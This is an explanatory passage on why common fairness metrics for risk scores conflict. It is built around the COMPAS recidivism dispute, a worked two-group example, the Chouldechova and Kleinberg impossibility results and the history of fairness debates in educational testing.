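# Conflicting fairness metrics in machine decisions, and whether a machine fairer than people is fair enough

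## Predictions about people and the main tests of fairness

Courts, lenders, employers and welfare agencies often make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another offence or an applicant will repay a loan. Statistical software now makes many of these predictions. A fairness metric is a numerical test of whether the predictions treat groups of people alike, such as men and women or Black and white defendants. According to *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022), dozens of these tests have been proposed. When the groups differ in how often the predicted event occurs, no predictor can pass all of the best-known tests at once.

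### The dispute over COMPAS

The conflict drew wide attention in 2016 during a dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, and courts across the United States use it in decisions on pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Its questionnaire covers prior arrests, employment, housing, drug use, criminal behaviour among friends and family, and personality. It has no question about race, as the philosopher Brian Hedden notes in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*.

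*Machine Bias*, a May 2016 investigation by the US non-profit newsroom ProPublica, alleged that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The article compared two people the tool had rated. One, rated high risk, faced no new charges afterwards. The other, rated low risk, later broke into a warehouse, stole thousands of dollars' worth of electronics and received an eight-year prison sentence.

Two cases prove little, so the reporters also counted. The companion article on method, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, starts from the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people whom the county had scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. (In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.) COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the tool labels 1 to 4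 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica treated every score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, because Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, tells users that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies. Reoffending meant a new arrest within two years, which is not the same thing as a new offence. The counts for Black and white defendants with two full years of records were these:

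| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest (44.85%) and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest (23.45%). Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have received a low score (47.72%, compared with 27.99% of Black defendants).

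Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company mainly argued that the tool treats Black and white defendants alike if those with a medium or high score are equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica's own counts support the premise fairly well, since 63% of the Black defendants with such a score reoffended and 59% of the white ones did. In a separate rebuttal, Flores and colleagues checked each score and found that it corresponded to about the same reoffending rate in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalyzed the same data and confirmed both sides' arithmetic.

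Northpointe also objected to ProPublica's method, arguing that it set the cut-off too low by grouping medium scores with high ones. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reported that counting only high scores widened the disparity, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of cut-offs, so this choice matters little.

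A stronger criticism came later from *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), which identifies a processing error that left too many reoffenders in the two-year data. A simple correction lowers the reoffending rate in that data from 45.1% to 36.2%. The error affects the figures for how reliable a high score is, because they are calculated from both reoffenders and non-reoffenders. It hardly changes the 44.85% and 23.45%, which are calculated only from people who did not reoffend. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds, but the 63% and 59% that Northpointe relies on are probably somewhat too high.

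The tests at issue require only three facts about each person: group, prediction and outcome. Neither side needed to know how COMPAS works inside, so outsiders could test it. ProPublica reported that the scores derive from 137 questions and that the company does not disclose the calculation. Northpointe's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 reply to another critical article, disputes part of this account, saying that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and are not used in the risk score.

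### Scores, thresholds and four kinds of result

From here on, a *score* is the predicted probability that a person has some *outcome*, such as reoffending or repaying a loan. COMPAS scores are deciles, which are ranks rather than probabilities, but the same reasoning applies to them. The *base rate* of a group is the share of its members who have the outcome. In ProPublica's data, the base rates are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

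Most decisions need a yes or a no, so the decision-maker picks a *threshold* and flags everyone whose score is at or above it. Four results are possible. A true positive is a flagged person who has the outcome, and a false positive is a flagged person who does not. A true negative is an unflagged person who does not have the outcome, and a false negative is an unflagged person who does. Of ProPublica's two defendants, the first was a false positive and the second a false negative.

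Three rates summarise these counts:

- The *false positive rate* is the share flagged among people without the outcome: FP / (FP + TN).
- The *false negative rate* is the share not flagged among people with the outcome: FN / (FN + TP).
- The *positive predictive value* is the share with the outcome among flagged people: TP / (TP + FP).

The first two rates are calculated among people who behaved the same way, and the third among people who received the same prediction. ProPublica and Northpointe were therefore dividing the same false positives by different totals.

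Where to put the threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose a false negative is k times as harmful as a false positive. Leaving a person with score s unflagged then does k × s harm on average, and flagging that person does 1 − s, so flagging does less harm once s exceeds 1/(1 + k). If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. Chouldechova cites estimates for criminal justice that put k anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15, which would mean thresholds from about 0.28 down to about 0.06 or lower. A decision-maker can hardly avoid judging how harmful the errors are, since any threshold implies some value of k.

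Being flagged can harm or help a person. A court flags people it expects to reoffend, while a bank may flag people it expects to repay. A false positive therefore harms the defendant but benefits the borrower, and Barocas and colleagues say this reversal often causes confusion.

Because real data are messy, the rest of this discussion uses an invented example. Two groups each have 1,000 people, and everyone scores either 0.8 or 0.2. In group A, 500 people score 0.8, and 400 of them have the outcome; the other 500 score 0.2, and 100 of them have it. In group B, 200 people score 0.8, and 160 of them have the outcome; the other 800 score 0.2, and 160 of them have it. The base rates are 50% in group A and 32% in group B. The rule flags everyone who scores 0.8.

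| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| False negatives | 100 | 160 |
| True negatives | 400 | 640 |

The rule is correct for 80% of the people in each group, so overall accuracy alone would show no difference between the groups.

### Four tests applied to the example

In the formulas below, P(x | y) means the share of people with x among those with y.

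*Demographic parity* requires the rule to flag an equal share of each group:

P(flagged | group A) = P(flagged | group B)

This test addresses the complaint that one group gets more of a burden, or less of a benefit, than another. In the example, the rule flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it fails the test by 30 percentage points. Some writers use a ratio instead. Where being flagged is a benefit, they allow the lower share to fall to four-fifths of the higher, following a rule of thumb in US employment law. In the example, the lower share is two-fifths of the higher.

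Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to demographic parity because it ignores who has the outcome. An employer could choose carefully in one group and at random in the other and still pass the test. A perfect predictor would fail it whenever the groups' base rates differ. In the example, it would flag 50% of group A and 32% of group B. Chouldechova considers the test well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

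*Equalized odds* is the alternative that Hardt and colleagues put forward. It requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

P(flagged | no outcome, group A) = P(flagged | no outcome, group B)

P(not flagged | outcome, group A) = P(not flagged | outcome, group B)

The test of equal error rates reflects ProPublica's complaint that people who behave in the same way run different risks of a wrong decision because they belong to different groups. The example fails this test for both kinds of error. The false positive rate is 100/500 = 20% in group A and 40/680 = 5.9% in group B. The false negative rate is 100/500 = 20% in group A and 160/320 = 50% in group B. If the outcome is reoffending, group A can complain that its members who would not reoffend are more than three times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. If the outcome is repaying a loan, group B can complain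 that the bank turns away half of its members who would repay.

A flawless predictor always passes this test because it makes no errors. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker version, *equal opportunity*, which applies only to people with the favourable outcome. In lending, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in each group, but the chances for those who would default may differ.

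Equalized odds also has a version for scores, which needs no threshold. *Balance for the negative class* requires people without the outcome to have the same average score in each group, and *balance for the positive class* requires the same for people with the outcome. Both conditions fail in the example, where the average for people without the outcome is 0.32 in group A and 0.24 in group B, and the average for people with it is 0.68 in group A and 0.50 in group B.

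*Predictive parity* requires equal positive predictive values:

P(outcome | flagged, group A) = P(outcome | flagged, group B)

This was Northpointe's test. It addresses the complaint that a flag is weaker evidence about members of one group, so an official who reads every flag the same way will be too hard on them or too generous. The example passes because 80% of the flagged people in each group have the outcome (400 of 500 in group A and 160 of 200 in group B).

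ProPublica tried to counter this argument with the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a medium or high score raises the odds that a person will reoffend. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica's reply to Northpointe inferred that a white defendant with such a score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. That does not follow, and ProPublica's own table shows that 63% of Black defendants with such scores reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants. The score raised the odds more for white defendants, but from a lower base rate.

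*Calibration within groups* applies to the score itself. For every score s and every group,

P(outcome | score s, group) = s

Calibration answers the complaint that the same score stands for different risks in different groups. The example passes this test exactly, because 80% of the people who score 0.8 have the outcome in both groups (400 of 500 and 160 of 200), as do 20% of the people who score 0.2 (100 of 500 and 160 of 800). Chouldechova uses a slightly weaker definition, in which a given score must correspond to the same frequency in each group, but the score need not equal that frequency. The difference is small, because relabelling the scores turns the weaker property into the stronger one.

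Calibration describes the whole group of people who receive a given score, so it does not establish that any one person with a score of 80% has an 80% chance of the outcome. It is also the test that developers are most likely to pass without trying. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model to predict income from US census data, without any fairness constraint, and its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. This tends to happen when the data include group membership or features from which it can be inferred.

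Calibration and predictive parity are the same requirement when there are only two possible scores. With more scores, a tool can meet the first and fail the second. Suppose a rule flags everyone who scores 0.6 or above. In one group it flags 100 people who score 0.9 and 100 who score 0.6, and in another it flags 50 who score 0.9 and 150 who score 0.6. Even if every score is perfectly calibrated, 75% of the flagged people in the first group have the outcome, compared with 67.5% in the second.

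### Other tests in the same family

Hedden lists eleven criteria that compare predictions with outcomes across groups. The example satisfies four of them and violates seven:

| Quantity that must be equal | Group A | Group B | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome frequency at each score (and equal to it) | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | yes |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | yes |
| Negative predictive value (share without the outcome among unflagged people) | 80% | 80% | yes |
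| Overall error rate | 20% | 20% | yes |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% | no |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5.9% | no |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% | no |
| Average score, people without the outcome | 0.32 | 0.24 | no |
| Average score, people with the outcome | 0.68 | 0.50 | no |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 1.00 | 0.12 | no |
| Number flagged divided by number with the outcome | 1.00 | 0.63 | no |

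Barocas and colleagues reduce the list to three basic ideas. *Independence* means that the score is statistically unrelated to group membership, and demographic parity applies this idea to yes-or-no decisions. *Separation* means that the score is unrelated to group membership among people with the same outcome, as in equalized odds. *Sufficiency* means that group membership doesn't help predict the outcome once the score is known. Calibration within groups and predictive parity both fall under sufficiency.

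All of these tests measure the gap between two groups on some rate, but not the level of the rate in either group. In the example, a bank could close the gap in false negative rates by raising group A's from 20% to 50%, which would help nobody in group B.

An analyst can also run any of the tests within a slice of the population, such as people with the same education or criminal record. ProPublica did something like this with a regression that held prior offences, age, sex and later reoffending constant, and reported that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score. The result of such a test depends on what the analyst holds constant. Barocas and colleagues give the case of an employer who discriminates by demanding more schooling than the job needs. A comparison among equally educated applicants would miss this discrimination.

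Adding more tests does not settle the matter either. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that if the data on two groups differ at all, a predictor can satisfy every criterion on a finite list and some other criterion will still show a difference. Roughly, each criterion compares one average across the groups, and two distributions can agree on any finite number of averages without being identical. The theorem holds even when base rates are equal. But it relies on a demanding idea of fairness, because it counts any difference in the groups' data as a potential violation, even one that nobody would complain about.

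### Fairness to individuals, counterfactuals and blindness to group

*Individual fairness* requires similar people to receive similar treatment. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) states this as D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), where d is the distance between persons x and y for the task at hand and D is the difference between their chances of each result. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of a loan may differ by at most ten percentage points. A sharp threshold can break this rule. If distance is the difference in scores, people at 0.8 and 0.2 are 0.6 apart, but a threshold between them makes one certain to get a flag and the other certain not to, so their chances differ by 1. The hard part is choosing d, and Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it. For insurance, *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*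 (2025) proposes using the policyholder's expected loss, a measure that is only as good as insurers' estimates of that loss.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a prediction as counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, with everything that group membership influences changed to match. In its example, a car insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers, who have more accidents, prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so the surcharge penalises them although they pose no greater risk. Testing for counterfactual fairness requires a model of what causes what, which the data alone cannot supply. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a simple summary figure for use with such a model, the fraction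 of people whose prediction would change if their group did.

Researchers dispute how far counterfactual fairness departs from the group tests. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any algorithm that meets the counterfactual definition also meets demographic parity, and that an algorithm that meets demographic parity needs only a trivial change to meet the counterfactual definition. Ricardo Silva, one of the definition's originators, rejects the equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). At least as the definitions stand, a rule can meet demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. For example, a rule that flagged members of group A born before July and members of group B born after June would flag about half of each group, but changing any person's group would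 reverse their result.

The simplest proposal, *fairness through unawareness*, is to leave group membership out of the data. This seldom achieves much, because other features carry the same information. Barocas and colleagues point out that a visit to a single website may be only slightly correlated with being female, but a whole browsing history can identify a person's sex quite accurately. Leaving the group out can even do harm. In the red-car example, a simple linear model that includes both race and car colour can use colour only as a sign of aggressive driving, so its predictions are counterfactually fair. Without race, the same model overcharges the group that likes red cars. COMPAS had no question about race but still produced the unequal error rates.

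### The same conflict in educational and employment testing

Test designers faced these problems half a century before COMPAS. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by employers and by bodies that receive federal funds, and people almost immediately began to suspect that the standardised tests both relied on were unfair. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed and matches its definitions of fairness to the modern ones.

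T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, proposed in the 1960s that a test is biased against a group if the grades it predicts for members of that group are consistently too low or too high. This standard is close to calibration. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported schools and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get. In 1966 Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in hiring as unequal chances of a job for people with equal chances of succeeding in it, an early form of individual fairness. Guion recognized that this definition is hard to apply because an employer can observe whether people succeed but not how likely they were to succeed.

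Critics replied that Cleary's test ignored the unequal error rates that arise when base rates differ. Robert Thorndike proposed in 1971 that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in each group. In the invented example this ratio is 1.00 for group A and 0.63 for group B, so the rule fails Thorndike's test, although it passes Cleary's.

In the same year, Richard Darlington put the rival definitions into a common form. Each specifies what the correlation between score and group must be, given how strongly the outcome correlates with group and with score. In the invented example, those two correlations are 0.18 and 0.58. Cleary's definition requires the first divided by the second, 0.31, which is the correlation between score and group in the example. Thorndike's requires 0.18. A third definition, which rules out any direct link between group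 and score once the outcome is taken into account, requires the product of the two, 0.11. The fourth, a relative of demographic parity, requires zero. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group. The modern impossibility proofs, described in the next section, have much the same exceptions.

The remaining modern definitions soon followed. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed what Hardt and colleagues would later call equal opportunity, and Robert Linn described predictive parity without endorsing it. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick added the equivalent of equalized odds in 1976, in a journal issue devoted to the subject.

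The work then more or less stopped. Several of the researchers had concluded that the choice between definitions depended on values, which statistics could not supply. Linn wrote that the values were implicit in the models and needed open discussion. Petersen and Novick wanted to drop group parity and weigh the social benefits of each selection policy directly. In 2001, Cole judged that thirty years of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair.

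Test designers still use one narrower technique. They compare people from different groups who have the same overall score and check whether the groups do equally well on a single question. If not, the designers examine the question and may drop it.

In 1981, with no public debate, the United States Employment Service began to rank each job-seeker only against members of the same ethnic group. Applying one cut-off to these rankings selects about the same share of every group, so the practice amounted to demographic parity, though it wasn't called that. It had become highly controversial by the mid-1980s, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

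## Why the tests cannot all be passed at once

In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell University, hoped to end the COMPAS dispute by reducing false positives without making a high score less reliable. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, four groups of scholars worked on the problem separately that year, and all concluded that no score could satisfy both sides. The difference in base rates makes it impossible, and the proofs need only school algebra.

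### Predictive parity and equal error rates

In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have the outcome and (1 − p)N do not. FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate and PPV is the positive predictive value.

1. The rule misses a fraction FNR of the people with the outcome and flags the rest, so the number of true positives is TP = (1 − FNR) × pN.
2. Among flagged people, a fraction PPV are true positives and a fraction 1 − PPV are false positives. Each true positive therefore comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, and FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
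3. The false positive rate divides the false positives by everyone without the outcome, so FPR = FP / [(1 − p)N].

Putting the first two lines into the third, N cancels:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova uses this identity to explain the COMPAS result. It only rearranges definitions, so it holds for any table of counts with at least one true positive. It holds for both groups of the invented example:

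| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 0.50/0.50 = 1 | 0.32/0.68 = 0.471 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Product (FPR) | 0.20 | 0.059 |

p/(1 − p) is the odds of the outcome, which depend on the group and not on the rule. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the other terms on the right-hand side are equal, so their false positive rates must be in the same proportion as their odds. In the example, that proportion is 1 to 0.471, or a little over two to one.

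Suppose better data allowed the rule to flag 80% of the people in group B who have the outcome, as it does in group A, while PPV stayed at 80%. The rule would then flag 320 people in group B, 256 of them correctly and 64 wrongly. Group B's false positive rate would be 64/680 = 9.4%, against 20% in group A. With equal PPV, both groups have the same ratio of false positives to true positives. Group A has more true positives because more of its members have the outcome, so it also has more false positives. Its false positive rate is higher because it has more false positives and fewer people without the outcome.

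In ProPublica's data, the odds of a new arrest are 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If COMPAS had given white defendants the same PPV (63%) and false negative rate (28%) as Black defendants, the white false positive rate would, by the identity, have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. Northpointe defended COMPAS on the grounds that its PPV was roughly equal for the two groups. Given the base rates, roughly equal PPV is a reason to expect the unequal error rates ProPublica found.

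The identity leaves a choice about which rate should differ. A decision-maker could equalize both PPV and the false positive rates, but the false negative rates would then differ. In the example, lowering group A's false positive rate to 5.9% would mean flagging only 147 of its 500 members who score 0.8, chosen by lot. The rule would then miss 76% of the people in group A who have the outcome. Chouldechova made the same calculation for COMPAS and found that the false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise from 28% to around 70%. Keeping PPV and the false negative rates equal instead leaves a gap in the false positive rates, as in the 9.4% case above.

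The remaining option is to equalize both error rates and let PPV differ, which Chouldechova thinks may be the best choice in some cases. Chouldechova tried this on the Broward County data by changing how the scores were interpreted. ProPublica reported that PPV stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. A high score then meant noticeably different things in the two groups, which Northpointe had wanted to avoid.

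When one threshold applies to everybody, the group with the higher base rate usually has the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, where the pattern holds at every shared threshold. If a flag brings a penalty, the group with the higher base rate is penalized more often, even among people who never have the outcome. Chouldechova shows that if a high score adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the difference in average sentence between non-reoffenders of the two groups is that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the COMPAS gap of 21.4 percentage points, adding ten months for everyone with a medium or high score would lengthen the sentences of Black non-reoffenders by 2.1 months more, on average, than those of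 white non-reoffenders.

The problem can persist even among people with similar records, because the identity applies within any subgroup, and base rates can differ there too. Chouldechova found that the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black non-reoffenders as for white ones. They were still 1.7 times as high when age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge were held constant.

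If PPV is 100%, then (1 − PPV)/PPV is zero, so the false positive rate is zero in every group, whatever the base rates. A very cautious rule that flags only people who are certain to have the outcome can therefore pass both tests, even if it misses most of the others who have it, provided it misses the same fraction in each group. Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, the only other way to pass both tests is with a rule that flags some people but never anyone with the outcome.

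### Calibration and equal average scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone has set a threshold. They require a score to meet three of the earlier conditions at once. The first is calibration within groups, which means that in each group, a fraction s of the people who score s have the outcome. The second is balance for the negative class, which means that people without the outcome have the same average score in each group. The third, balance for the positive class, is the same requirement for people with the outcome.

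The proof starts by adding up everyone's score in one group. If n people score s, their scores add up to n × s, and calibration requires that n × s of them have the outcome. This is true at every score, so the total of all the scores in the group equals the number of people with the outcome, pN. Now let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. There are (1 − p)N people of the one kind and pN of the other, so the total is also (1 − p)N × x + pN × y. Setting the two totals equal and dividing by N gives

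(1 − p)x + py = p

In group A, x is 0.32 and y is 0.68, and 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.5. In group B, x is about 0.235 and y is 0.5, and 0.68 × 0.235 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.32. Each total matches that group's base rate.

To see when two groups can share x and y, move py to the right-hand side, which gives (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). If y is less than 1, this can be divided through:

x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is again the odds of the outcome. Two groups with the same x and the same y have the same left-hand side, and so the same odds and the same base rate, unless y = 1. If their base rates differ, y must therefore be 1, and then x must be 0. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, these averages require perfect prediction, with everyone who has the outcome scoring exactly 1 and everyone else scoring exactly 0.

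A perfect score would give 0 to people without the outcome and 1 to people with it. The equation (1 − p)x = p(1 − y) means that, under calibration, the total excess above 0 among people without the outcome must equal the total shortfall below 1 among people with it. In group A, each total is 500 × 0.32 = 160 points. Group B has the same totals, but the excess is spread over 680 people and the shortfall over only 320. People in group B therefore have lower average scores, and look safer, than people in group A with the same outcome.

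More accurate scores reduce these differences but don't eliminate them. If new information raised y in group B to 0.68, the same as in group A, and calibration still held, the equation would give group B an x of 0.15, less than half of group A's 0.32.

Kleinberg's theorem and Chouldechova's identity are closely related but rule out slightly different things. The theorem allows a calibrated score to have equal error rates at some threshold. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* gives an example with two groups of 50 people, where 40 have the outcome in the first group and 10 in the second. A rule flags everyone with the outcome, along with 2 of the 10 people without it in the first group and 8 of the 40 in the second. Both groups then have a false negative rate of zero and a false positive rate of 20%. If flagged people score 40/42 in the first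 group and 10/18 in the second, and everyone else scores 0, the score is also perfectly calibrated. But PPV is 95% in the first group and 56% in the second, and the average scores are unequal too. Equal error rates are also unlikely in practice, because moving the threshold traces out a curve of possible error rates for each group, and the rates can be equal only where the two curves meet.

### Demographic parity and the other tests

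Demographic parity has not come into the argument so far. Smola and Smola prove a theorem about every pair of the three basic ideas, independence, separation and sufficiency. In their version for scores, demographic parity means that the two groups have the same distribution of scores, and equalized odds means that they have the same distribution among people with the same outcome. When the base rates differ, this is what each pair permits:

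| Tests passed together | What can pass both |
|---|---|
| Equalized odds and calibration | Only a perfect score |
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Only a useless score, unrelated to the outcome |
| Demographic parity and calibration | Nothing |

The conflict between equalized odds and calibration is the one already proved. For demographic parity and equalized odds, a short calculation by McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, gives the exact size of the conflict. The share of a group that a rule flags is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR. If both groups have the same error rates, subtracting one group's share from the other's leaves

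gap in shares flagged = (1 − FNR − FPR) × gap in base rates

With unequal base rates, the gap closes only if 1 − FNR = FPR, meaning the rule flags people with the outcome at the same rate as people without it, as a lottery would. An imperfect rule that does better than a lottery leaves a gap greater than zero but smaller than the difference in base rates. If both error rates were 20% in both groups of the example, the rule would flag 50% of group A and 39.2% of group B, a gap of 10.8 points, or 0.6 times the 18-point difference in base rates.

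Kleinberg and colleagues remark that demographic parity is inconsistent with their two balance conditions when base rates differ. That is slightly too strong, because giving everybody the same score, such as 0.41, meets all three conditions, although such a score is useless.

A score that meets demographic parity cannot be calibrated if the groups have different base rates. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, as the first step of Kleinberg's proof showed, so the groups' average scores must differ, which demographic parity does not allow. This is true even of scores that don't distinguish between people within a group. Suppose the base rate is 0.50 in group A and 0.32 in group B. Giving everyone their group's base rate as a score is calibrated but violates demographic parity. Giving everyone 0.41 satisfies demographic parity, but the score is then too low for group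 A and too high for group B.

For yes-or-no decisions, the last row of the table depends on sufficiency covering unflagged people as well as flagged ones. Demographic parity is compatible with predictive parity, which requires only equal PPV. Suppose the rule flags all 200 people who score 0.8 in group B but only 200 of the 500 in group A, chosen by lot. It flags 20% of each group, and 80% of the flagged people in each group have the outcome, so it passes both tests. But among the people it does not flag, 42.5% have the outcome in group A and 20% in group B. The rule also misses 68% of the people with the outcome in group A, against 50% in group B. If the flag is a loan offer, 300 people in group A are turned down with scores that would have got them a loan in group B.

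A decision-maker who doesn't want to flag fewer people in group A can instead achieve demographic parity by flagging more people in group B. Matching group A's 500 flags means flagging the 200 people in group B who score 0.8 and another 300 who score 0.2, of whom only 60 have the outcome. The rule then has 220 true positives among 500 flags, so PPV in group B drops from 80% to 44%. The false negative rate there falls from 50% to 31%, but the false positive rate rises from 5.9% to 41%, about twice group A's, so the two groups' error rates are still unequal.

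Equalizing the error rates does less damage to PPV. With both rates at 20% in group B, the rule would have 256 true positives and 136 false positives. Its PPV would be 256/392, or about 65%, compared with 80% in group A. The example's scores cannot achieve this because too few people with the outcome in group B score 0.8. Both groups can have a false positive rate of about 13.5% and a false negative rate of about 46% if the rule passes over about 160 of group A's high scorers at random and flags about 65 of group B's low scorers. PPV is again 80% in group A and about 65% in group B.

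These repairs can give two people with the same score different decisions because they belong to different groups, a drawback that the rates do not show. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) observes that a single threshold for all groups typically cannot satisfy independence, separation or sufficiency in the decisions.

Thorndike's 1971 test compares the number of people flagged with the number who have the outcome. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, proves that this test also conflicts both with equalized odds and with equal predictive values for flagged and unflagged people. COMPAS fails Thorndike's test, though this drew less attention than its error rates. It gave a medium or high score to 58.8% of Black defendants and 34.8% of white defendants, while 51.4% of all Black defendants and 39.3% of all white defendants were arrested again. By this measure, it overpredicted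 rearrest for Black defendants and underpredicted it for white defendants.

The ratio in Thorndike's test equals (1 − FNR)/PPV, so a rule can equalize the ratio, PPV and the false negative rate together across groups. Its false positive rates will then differ, as Chouldechova's identity requires. Miconi concludes that when base rates differ, a critic can portray any imperfect predictor as biased by choosing a suitable measure.

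### What the proofs assume

Equal base rates remove the conflict, but they do not guarantee that a score passes every test. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that giving everyone the shared base rate as a score then meets all three of their conditions and demographic parity, but does not distinguish between people. To pass, a more informative score has to be about equally informative in both groups. Suppose both groups have a base rate of 50%, and calibrated scores are 0.8 or 0.2 in the first group and 0.6 or 0.4 in the second, with half of each group at each score. People without the outcome average 0.32 in the first group and 0.48 in the second, so the score fails balance for the negative class.

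Perfect prediction also removes the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, but even a perfect predictor fails demographic parity when base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting their three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

The proofs do not assume that anyone is prejudiced or that the data are wrong or incomplete. Kleinberg and colleagues even suppose that the predictor is given the exact rate of the outcome among people with each combination of recorded features, which no real developer knows. The proofs hold whether or not the predictor uses group membership, and even if it makes some decisions at random. The scores can come from a questionnaire, a neural network or a hunch, because the algebra uses only the scores, the outcomes and the groups.

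The same limit therefore applies to human decision-makers, as both Kleinberg and colleagues and Miconi state. A judge who decides whom to detain before trial produces the same four kinds of result as a rule that flags people. If the judge's predictions are imperfect, the base rates differ and the people detained are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, then the judge's error rates must be unequal across the groups, unless the judge never detains anyone wrongly. This holds even if the judge never writes down a probability. The unequal false positive rates of COMPAS are therefore not enough reason to prefer judges. Judges could be better or worse than COMPAS on that measure, and finding out requires counting their errors too.

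The theorem implies that some gap must exist, but it does not make any particular gap unavoidable, and Miconi warns against using it "as a cover for obvious injustices". If an official in the example also flagged 100 people in group A who score 0.2, out of dislike for the group, PPV there would fall from 80% to 70%, and the false positive rate would rise from 20% to 36%. Group A would then be worse off than group B on both measures, and the difference in base rates would have required neither change.

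Recorded base rates may also misstate the real difference between groups. COMPAS researchers observe arrests, but courts care about reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that put police clearance rates at 46% for violent crimes and 19.4% for property crimes. Many offenders therefore never appear in the data. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, the recorded base rates could differ even if the true rates were the same. The theorem would then still apply to predictions of arrest but not to predictions of reoffending, though nobody could use the arrest data to check the latter.

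The proofs also take base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, people choose whether to comply with a rule based on how the institution will classify them and what the consequences will be. The institution first equalizes the error rates, partly by making some decisions at random. It then adjusts the size of the penalty or reward in each group until both groups comply at the same rate. For example, if a fine led 70% of one group to comply but only 50% of the other, the institution would raise the fine for the second group until 70% of its members complied too.

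When the two groups have equal base rates and equal error rates, their tables of results are identical, so predictive parity holds along with equalized odds. The method can work only for outcomes that people can change in response to incentives, such as paying a tax, so it would be no use for predicting a disease. Its drawback is that the same flag may carry a heavier penalty for members of one group. Penn and Patty compare this with income-scaled fines and means-tested benefits, where institutions already attach different consequences to the same decision.

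## How far the conflict can be reduced

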